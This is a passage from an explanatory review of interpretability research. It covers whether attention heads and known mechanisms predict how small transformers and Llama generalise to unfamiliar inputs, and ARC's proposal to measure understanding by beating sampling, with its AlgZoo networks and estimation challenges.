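| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither. Every model learned to classify at least 99 per cent of such strings correctly, but that doesn't show which rule it had learned. Li and colleagues then ran the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model should accept all of these if it follows the counting rule and reject them all if it follows the nesting rule.

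The models had one, two or three layers and differed in a few other training settings, their random starting weights and the order of their examples. Their behaviour on the new strings varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every string, and 61 of those had one layer. Three rejected every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18 accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and had no visible effect until the strings changed.

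### A forecast from attention

Each attention head in a transformer determines how much information each position in a text receives from each earlier position. Li and colleagues recorded each head's attention to each bracket from the marker after the last bracket, where the model produces its answer.

In `())(`, the running total first drops below zero at the third bracket, so that bracket is a violation of the nesting rule. Some heads separated violations from the other brackets, for instance by giving every violation more than a certain amount of attention and every other bracket less, or the other way round. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated the two on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both.

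Li and colleagues predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. Li and colleagues note that a transformer can also check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly, in which case no head would stand out.

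They also compared forecasts on models not used to fit them. They scored each forecast by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. A forecast based on whether a model had a hierarchical head scored 0.85, but one that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95.

The order reversed when the test models had a combination of settings that the forecasts had never been fitted to. Forecasts based on the settings alone scored 0.54, and those based on the hierarchical heads scored 0.73. This fits the earlier point that a network's training is a good guide to others trained the same way. Looking inside was most useful when there was no experience of similar models, although a score of 0.73 still leaves many mistakes.

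### Heads that worked against the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This removed the attention patterns and changed nothing else.

There were two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations only if the last bracket in the string is a violation, and otherwise favour the other brackets. Every new string's running total ends at zero, so its last bracket is never a violation, and sign-matching heads should favour the other brackets.

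Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the new strings after the change, as one would expect if those heads help with nesting. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had hindered nesting, even though models that had them were more likely to follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues got the same results when they changed one head at a time, and when they gave each head its average pattern instead of an even one.

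Something can predict a behavior even if it works against that behavior. Worn brake pads, for example, are fair evidence that someone drives fast, even though braking slows the car. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new strings.

The result is also narrower than it first appears, because this comparison sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the forecast had used heads sorted by their behaviour on familiar ones. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, evening out the attention tended to make models with either type of head worse at nesting. So the heads used in the forecast seem, on the whole, to have helped. The clearest cases of heads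 that hindered the rule come from a group that could be identified only by running the new strings.

The same intervention had very different effects on familiar and new strings. Evening out all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6 per cent on average, and the size of that effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who intervened only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that take over on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

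### Turning statements into questions

In a second study, Li and colleagues examined 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. A model could get the question right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these were the same word in every training sentence.

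In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does". Moving "does" to the front gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving "doesn't" gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

This time Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three of the six layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had one, and 76 per cent of those mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly used the rule, 85 per cent had such a head. These figures imply that about 40 per cent of the models without one also mostly used the rule, so the head was a useful sign but weaker than in the bracket models. One reason may be that a head that simply attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test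 on familiar sentences.

Evening out these heads' attention made almost no difference on familiar or new sentences. The heads therefore helped predict the rule but seemed neither to support nor to hinder it. Accordingly, Li and colleagues call the bracket heads that worked against their rule a "proof of existence", meaning that such heads can occur, not that they usually do.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is working

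Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from the other end. They took mechanisms that earlier experiments had found in language models and asked whether these could be used to predict if a model's answer would be right. Most of their tests used Meta's Llama 3 8B on five tasks:

- pick out the name that appears only once in a short passage
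- judge whether a price falls within a given range
- give the country that a city is in
- answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from

They then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by adding typos to the question about prices or using Chinese names in the passage. All the changes made the model less accurate.

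In the first task, Llama might have to complete "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". The right answer is Anna, the first of the two names. Llama computes whether the answer is the first or second name, then uses this position to retrieve the name. To locate the activations that carry the position, Huang and colleagues searched for a set that changed the answer as the mechanism implies when they copied it from one run into another.

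Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of copying to check a new input. Suppose the new passage has Chinese names, and the answer is the second one. The researchers run Llama on it, copy the activations that carry the position, and paste them into a run on the passage about Anna and Ben. If Llama has worked out the position properly, its answer in that run should change from Anna to Ben. They repeat this with other passages that Llama is known to get right, and calculate

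score = runs with the expected answer ÷ all runs

If 18 of 20 runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that Llama isn't using its normal mechanism on the new passage, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Their second method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no pasted runs. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the position from the same activations, using passages that Llama answered correctly. On a new passage, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely position. A score of 0.97 suggests the mechanism is working normally. A score of 0.55 suggests the activations fall between "first" and "second", which is a reason to doubt the answer.

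The obvious alternative, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism, is to use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations chosen without regard to their function.

### How well the mechanisms predicted right answers

Huang and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random right answer above a random wrong one. With the original wording, knowing the mechanism helped only sometimes. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the task with names, compared with 0.935 for confidence, but did slightly worse than confidence on the multiple-choice questions. For the price and Harry Potter tasks, an ordinary classifier that read the activations at the end of the prompt did at least as well as any other method.

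The mechanisms helped more when the conditions changed. The table gives scores for some of these changes, using the better-scoring version of each method.

| Task and change | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: labels in Japanese | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
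| Multiple choice: distracting fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.78 for the change of currency but only 0.61 for the Chinese names.

In a further test with cities, confidence became a worse guide to whether Llama was right when the model made more mistakes, but counterfactual simulation did not. Huang and colleagues began each prompt with two example cities and their country, and varied the country. When both cities were in Vietnam, Llama was right 89 per cent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When both were in Suriname, Llama was right only 72 per cent of the time, and the score for confidence fell to 0.74,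 while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

However, counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new input, so it can be used to flag a particular answer to a user but not to predict which kinds of input will cause trouble. Li and colleagues made that more ambitious kind of prediction, since they had looked only at familiar strings.

The changed conditions were also not strictly out-of-distribution. Huang and colleagues couldn't inspect all of Llama's training data, so they counted an input as unfamiliar if it called for the same mechanism but differed in some irrelevant way. The training data must have included many pound signs and typing errors. The results therefore show how well the methods work on awkward versions of a known task, which is useful but an easier test than entirely new inputs.

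Even correctly identified causes were not always good predictors. Copying some activations from Llama's early layers changed its answers almost exactly as the mechanism implies, but the same activations were poor predictors of whether its answers were right. Huang and colleagues think this is because Llama computes them easily, even when it goes on to answer wrongly. Similarly, a pupil who miscopies a sum from the board will get the wrong answer, but if the whole class copies it correctly, the copying won't show who will make a mistake later.

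### Predicting without knowing the cause

An account is causally faithful if it correctly identifies the parts that produce a behaviour. This is different from being able to predict the behaviour. The bracket heads could be used to predict a rule even though they hindered it, and Llama's early layers affected answers that they couldn't be used to predict.

Doctors have long used signs whose causes they didn't know. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body handles cholesterol. They looked for similar markers in networks that classify images. The activations near the end of such a network can be treated as coordinates, so that each picture of a cat is a point and all the cat pictures form a cloud. Among other things,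 Chou and colleagues measured how many directions such clouds spread out in.

Chou and colleagues trained networks on one set of object types, then tested how well the networks' activations could be used to tell new types apart. Some networks that were almost equally accurate on familiar types differed a great deal on new ones. Networks whose clouds of activations spread out in fewer directions tended to do worse. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had become too specialised in the objects they were trained on.

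They then tried the markers on 20 published network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on the familiar task, but where the older weights scored better on the markers, they also did better on new types of object. In those cases, someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the wrong version. Using the markers could have prevented this without anyone tracing a circuit.

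Circuits can serve as signs too. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers and several visual styles of picture. For each classifier, they extracted the circuit it uses for each type of object in each style, then calculated

score = average similarity of circuits for the same type − average similarity of circuits for different types

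A high score means that a classifier uses much the same circuit for dogs in different styles, and a different one for horses. On one standard collection of pictures, ranking the classifiers by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ranking them by their accuracy on a new style. Ranking them by similarity of activations gave at most 0.58. This is good evidence that circuits can carry information about new inputs that activations do not. The method assumes that classifiers with higher accuracy on new styles also have higher scores. Banerjee and colleagues checked this on three collections of pictures but did not prove it.

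These signs are useful for choosing between networks or deciding which answers to check. But they may not cause the behavior they predict, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm. A developer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to encourage nesting would probably make the model worse at it. To change the behavior, she needs a causal account that holds for the inputs she cares about.

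Of the heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, 77 per cent still did so reliably on new ones. For the rest, a description that was accurate on familiar strings no longer held. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which features that affected a model's behaviour on one kind of input did not affect it on another. But some causal accounts do predict behaviour on new inputs. In a 2026 study that Li and colleagues mention, Wes Gurnee and others inspected attention patterns in a language model, worked out from them how it might go wrong, and confirmed this by constructing a kind of visual illusion for it.

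### Larger models and harder problems

The bracket models had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and the models that formed questions had about 19 million, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and patterns to be harder to recognise when nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned. They also needed dozens or hundreds of comparable models whose behaviour on new inputs they could measure. No one trains hundreds of versions of a leading commercial model, so it would be hard to establish that versions with a particular kind of head tend to follow a particular rule. The warning that models with perfect results on familiar inputs may have learned quite different rules probably still applies to large models, because it doesn't depend on a model being small.

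Huang and colleagues' approach is closer to practical use, since it needs only one model. Counterfactual simulation also beat confidence on a model with 13 billion weights, on the original form of the task with cities, but they lacked the computing power to try it on one with 70 billion. A bigger obstacle is that someone has to know the mechanism first. For the multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how Llama picks an option, not how it works out the law or algebra, and the gain over confidence was small. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures on new kinds of input is still a significant challenge for research on the insides of networks.

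A competition now under way addresses the same question for much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve problems like those in school mathematics olympiads. The companion contest is about the best models from that olympiad. Each entrant gets a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The entrant's program must decide whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions.

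One of the problems asks for a length in a triangle with given sides. The organisers have written a short program that calculates the answer for other sides, so they can generate as many versions as they need. They can also reword a problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typing errors, or remove a fact needed to solve it. The older model GPT-5.2 always solved the original triangle problem but solved the reworded one only 60 per cent of the time. On another problem, typing errors reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60 to 30 per cent. The organisers give these as examples of large drops, so the two results don't show how fragile the models usually are.

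Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. The first is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations at the end of the problem. It was right 58 per cent of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The second uses signals of the model's confidence while it writes out its reasoning, and was right 69 per cent of the time (± about 10 points).

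Štefánik and colleagues take this to show that a model's insides contain some information about whether its answer will survive a change. That is reasonable for the confidence signals, but the evidence from the probe is much weaker, because the bottom of its range is barely above guessing and the figure comes from whichever layer worked best. The margins are also too wide to be sure that confidence is the better of the two. Neither method uses a known mechanism, so the comparison doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' results, but it does show how much harder the task becomes when nobody knows how the model solves the problem.

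No results from the competition had appeared by early October 2026. Its website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a 25 October deadline for entries and an 11 December workshop. The final test will use 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, so it should be much more informative than the early figures. But entrants may use any statistics, including the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, so a program could win without identifying any mechanism. To learn whether mechanisms helped, the organisers would have to compare the winner with the best entry that relied on confidence alone.

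## Can understanding of a network be measured?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, has proposed measuring understanding of a network by comparison with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling requires no knowledge of the network's mechanisms. Under ARC's proposal, explaining a network means estimating its average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

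### Deducing an average

Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and its error is easy to predict. Suppose a network is right on 95.3 per cent of inputs, and someone who doesn't know this tests it on random ones. Her estimate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points if she tests 100 inputs, and by about 0.2 if she tests 10,000. Each extra digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs, but she doesn't have to know anything about the network.

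A mechanistic estimate is one that a person or algorithm deduces from the network's structure. It can be very crude. For example, if a network has to choose between ten options, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before anyone has analysed it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how strict the idea is. Suppose a network's structure initially suggests that its average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. If there are 1,024 possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the known structure connects the tested inputs with the rest. This seems perverse, since the sampling estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. ARC's answer is that if the network always gives 1, there is a reason, and a mechanistic estimate of 1 requires knowing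 that reason, while sampling only shows that one exists.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account from inside the organisation, says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole network or in its parts. The reasoning is that training selects a network for looking good to its developers, so its good behaviour on the inputs they try is weak evidence of how it behaves on others.

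### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network, θ its weights and ε the tolerance, which is smaller when someone wants a more accurate answer. For each design of network there should be a single estimating algorithm. For each set of weights there should be an explanation, π, whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of the list of weights. Given θ, π and ε, the algorithm should keep within two bounds:

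time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run M once

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of M's outputs

The variance measures how much the outputs differ from one input to another. If ε is 0.1, the algorithm has time for about 100 runs, and its error should be at most a tenth of the outputs' standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If ε is 0.01, it has time for about 10,000 runs, and its error should be at most a hundredth of the standard deviation. Sampling achieves these bounds, on average, with 1/ε² random inputs.

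As it stands, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. The algorithm now has to estimate the average over x for whichever c it receives, and its squared error must be small enough on average over random values of c:

average over c of (estimate − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance for c)

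If c is 40 bits long, it can take about a trillion values, and an explanation no longer than the weights is too short to list an answer for each.

The main argument for the principle is that when a simple estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, something in the structure must be causing the error, and an explanation can identify it. For example, suppose a small circuit outputs 1 when two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of random inputs, so someone who treats them as independent will estimate that the circuit outputs 1 for 1/16 of inputs. The correct fraction is 1/8, and the fact that both conditions use x₂ is enough to explain the difference.

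Sometimes a network's behaviour has no further explanation. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs ignores all but the first ten and, by accident, outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. No explanation can account for the 49 per cent, but one can show that only ten inputs matter, and the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations to get the exact figure. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50.

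A good explanation isn't much use if nobody can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as it goes, in about the time that training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives a reason for tracking the training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything except what it does from its code in a reasonable time. If a network's weights were like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless. Lillicrap and Kording also turned to training because finished networks seemed too complicated, but they wanted an account that people could follow.

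### An event too rare to sample

ARC's interest in beating sampling comes from rare disasters. Imagine a program that checks a model's outputs and labels each one catastrophic or not. A developer wants to know how often the label will be "catastrophic". If she studies the checking program and finds that it uses this label only when three separate conditions are all met, and each condition is met once in a million inputs, then

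10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such case, which at a billion runs a second would take more than 30 years. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs. (This is only partly a mechanistic estimate, since it still uses sampling for each condition. ARC says that knowing the structure of the conditions themselves could reduce the work further.)

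The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes the others no more likely. If all three had the same trigger and always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. If meeting the first condition gave each of the others an independent one-in-two chance, the probability would be one in four million. The three million runs can't confirm the figure of 10⁻¹⁸, because they would almost certainly contain no catastrophe even if the true probability were one in ten billion. The developer therefore has to use the structure of the model and the checking program to establish independence, which is nearly all the difficulty of the problem.

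The example also shows that matching sampling is a low standard for rare events. An algorithm that always answered 0 would have a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶ here, and would stay within the principle's error bound unless it was given time for more than 10¹⁸ runs. ARC hopes that an algorithm which matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

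### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, which ARC published as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC has worked longest on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. When the list has only two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one.

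These recurrent networks read the numbers one at a time and carry their activations over from each step to the next. ARC built one by hand with two hidden units, a and b, which both start at 0. When the network reads a number x, they change as follows:

new a = max(0, x − a + b)

new b = max(0, a − b − x)

At the end, the output for the first position is a − b and the output for the second is b − a. The network's answer is the position with the larger output. The network has ten weights, each 1 or −1.

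When the inputs are 3 and then 1, a is 3 and b is max(0, −3) = 0 after the first number. After the second, a is max(0, 1 − 3 + 0) = 0 and b is max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The outputs are −2 and 2. The second output is larger, so the network's answer is the second position. This is correct, since 1 is the smaller number.

We can show that the network is 100 per cent accurate, leaving out ties, without running it on any random inputs. After the network reads the first number, a − b equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After it reads the second, a − b equals the second number minus the first. The first position wins exactly when this difference is positive, which is when the first number is smaller.

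ARC also trained a network of the same design, and it gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 times. Its weights aren't as neat. After rescaling the units in a way that doesn't affect the answers, ARC showed that the possible inputs fall into six regions. In every region, the second output minus the first is

p × first number − q × second number

where p and q are positive but differ between regions. In four of the regions, it is enough that the right one of p and q is the larger. In the other two, p and q have to be almost equal, and training had made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in two very thin slices of these regions, where the two numbers are nearly the same. Together the slices make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This took a handful of calculations,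 whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

### Counting surprise

ARC also uses a more demanding measure, surprise accounting, to judge whether an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true carries one bit of surprise, and a fact with a one-in-2,048 chance carries 11, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is the surprise of everything we had to check for the explanation, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy once we have the explanation.

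For the trained ten-weight network, the second part is close to zero because the explanation gives the error rate almost exactly. The first part adds up as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of p and q is larger, in 4 regions | 4 |
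| That p and q are equal to within one part in 2,048, in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly, if only one random set of weights in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) would do the task as well, training had to supply 40 bits. ARC thinks 40 is plausible here, because training probably had to make p and q almost equal. But it didn't measure the figure separately, so its claim to fully understand the network rests partly on judgement.

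The measure penalises explanations that go through a network case by case. ARC did that with the six regions, and calls its analysis fairly "brute force". In a deeper network the number of regions grows exponentially, and checking each one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. Such a network could have a low total only if it were compressible, so that an account of it could be much shorter than the list of cases.

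### From 32 weights to 432

ARC has studied two larger networks from the same family. The table compares them with the smallest one.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None yet |

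The 32-weight network already has too many regions for a case-by-case account to be satisfactory. ARC used approximate symmetries to treat several similar cases as one. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smallest one.

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, and ARC can describe several of them. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another holds how much the latest number exceeds that maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. If the list begins 2, 5, 3, these units hold about 2 and 3 after the second number, and about 5 and 0 after the third. Three more units hold how far the latest number falls below a maximum. One of them uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave out one of the earlier numbers. ARC extended the idea of leaving one number out to build a network by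 hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

Many researchers would count this as a good start on an explanation. Cammarata and colleagues also rebuilt their curve detectors by hand, and the result was persuasive evidence. But ARC's hand-built network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has 16, so it can't be a copy, and ARC hasn't been able to match most of the trained network's units to it. Eleven of the 16 are still largely unexplained, and most of those have dense connections. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors add up. So ARC can say a good deal about how the trained network works but can't deduce that it is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than, say, 90 or 99.

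ARC has challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. Sampling a network this small takes very little computation, so nobody needs another method just to find its accuracy. ARC set the challenge because it expects people to need an easy way of understanding networks with a few hundred weights before they can fully understand models with billions.

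Some readers took up the challenge in the comments on the *AlgZoo* post. One fitted the activity of four units with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Another described how the network keeps track of positions with a pattern that rotates as the numbers arrive, and a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. When someone asked for an estimate of the accuracy deduced from the weights rather than from observed correlations, this reader gave more analysis of the mechanism but no estimate. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that meets the challenge.

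### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with much larger networks that haven't learned anything. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (networks made of plain layers of units) with random weights. They estimated a given network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

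A single unit shows the principle. Suppose a unit receives two random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, through weights of 3 and −1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a variance of 3² + 1², or 10. The unit replaces negative sums with 0, and there is a formula for the average that results:

average activation = √10 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.26

A thousand random runs would typically give this figure to within about 0.06, but the formula gives it exactly.

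In the next layer the formula is no longer exact, because that layer's inputs don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the averages, then measures how pairs of units vary together, and then how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Their method calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. In a wide layer each sum has many small contributions, so it stays close to a bell curve and the first few cumulants are enough. If the method stops at the Kth kind of cumulant, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in a layer.

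Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, up to a constant factor. The proof covers small error tolerances and a restricted class of units, though the experiments used ordinary ones. With 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but sampling often took less time to run. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to code that nobody had seriously tried to speed up.

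The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many samples would nearly always include no such event, and guessing zero would be more accurate on average than estimating the probability from them.

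So ARC can deduce the behaviour of a random network with over 300,000 weights but not that of a trained one with 432. Part of the reason is that training gives each unit its own history. Lillicrap and Kording gave the same reason for not treating a brain like a gas, since each cell has its own history too. In a random network with enough units, their peculiarities largely average out. After training, particular departures from the bell curve that involve many units at once can become important, and a method that tracks only the first few cumulants will miss them.

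ARC suspects that the method could handle trained networks if it received advice about which departures to track, updated after every step of training. It compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and this update to the inductive step, which is still missing. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

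### A contest about deep networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd have invited outsiders to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that these methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible method to avoid sampling completely.

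The first phase gave this expectation little support. Its networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports ranking about tenth with a cumulant method. These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best possible algorithm, not the best found so far, but clever sampling is still a strong competitor for deep networks, even random ones.

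If one entrant's account is right, the contest has also raised a problem for the measure. The blogger jamesrahenry, who finished in the middle of the table in the first phase, describes two teams that made a formula's answers three times more accurate by multiplying them by a constant of about 0.992, which they had found by trial and error. Nobody could say why it worked. The change greatly improved the teams' methods, as measured by error for a given amount of computation, without improving their understanding.

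The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to recognise that the score doesn't capture everything it means by understanding. It offers a separate prize, awarded at its own discretion, for the method that most improves understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* express less interest in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

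### Proofs and virtues

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a different measure: how short a proof can be that guarantees a network at least a certain accuracy. They worked with small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. The most obvious proof runs the network on every possible list, which establishes its exact accuracy but explains nothing. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output can write a much shorter proof by checking the weights responsible.

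Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations of the network led to higher guaranteed accuracy. Anyone can check the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee, so this measure depends less on judgement than surprise accounting does.

Its weakness is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each of up to 0.01 in either direction. Without more information about the errors, a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way and adding up to 1. If they are independent, their total will usually be no more than about 0.1. Gross and colleagues found that patternless errors like these build up and are a major obstacle to short proofs. A mechanistic estimate can treat the errors as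 random, so that most of them cancel, which makes it more practical for larger networks. But it gives no guarantee, and it will be badly wrong if the errors turn out to be related, like the three conditions with a shared trigger.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi doubt that any single number is enough to measure understanding. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they drew a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Besides accuracy, the list includes simplicity, fruitfulness (leading to new discoveries) and the ability to unify facts that had seemed separate. It also includes the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The constant of 0.992 does badly on most of these virtues. It improves accuracy, but it unifies nothing, and the number was found only by trial and error.

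Ayonrinde and Jaburi found compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the virtues. Their list is better than ARC's measures for identifying what is wrong with an unsatisfying explanation. It is less useful for choosing between two decent ones, because the virtues can conflict and aren't weighted. They also acknowledge that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity.

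### Explanations that nobody can read

One objection to ARC's proposal is that it may have nothing to do with understanding. The principle allows an explanation to be as long as the list of weights. If nobody can read the explanation, nobody understands the network by the standards of Strevens, Hills, or De Regt and Dieks, even if the estimate is good.

ARC replies that its explanations are meant for an algorithm and that it never sought human understanding. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because networks in general contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully. Most research on the insides of networks aims for partial human understanding, while ARC wants complete algorithmic understanding. *AlgZoo* suggests that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for ARC's approach.

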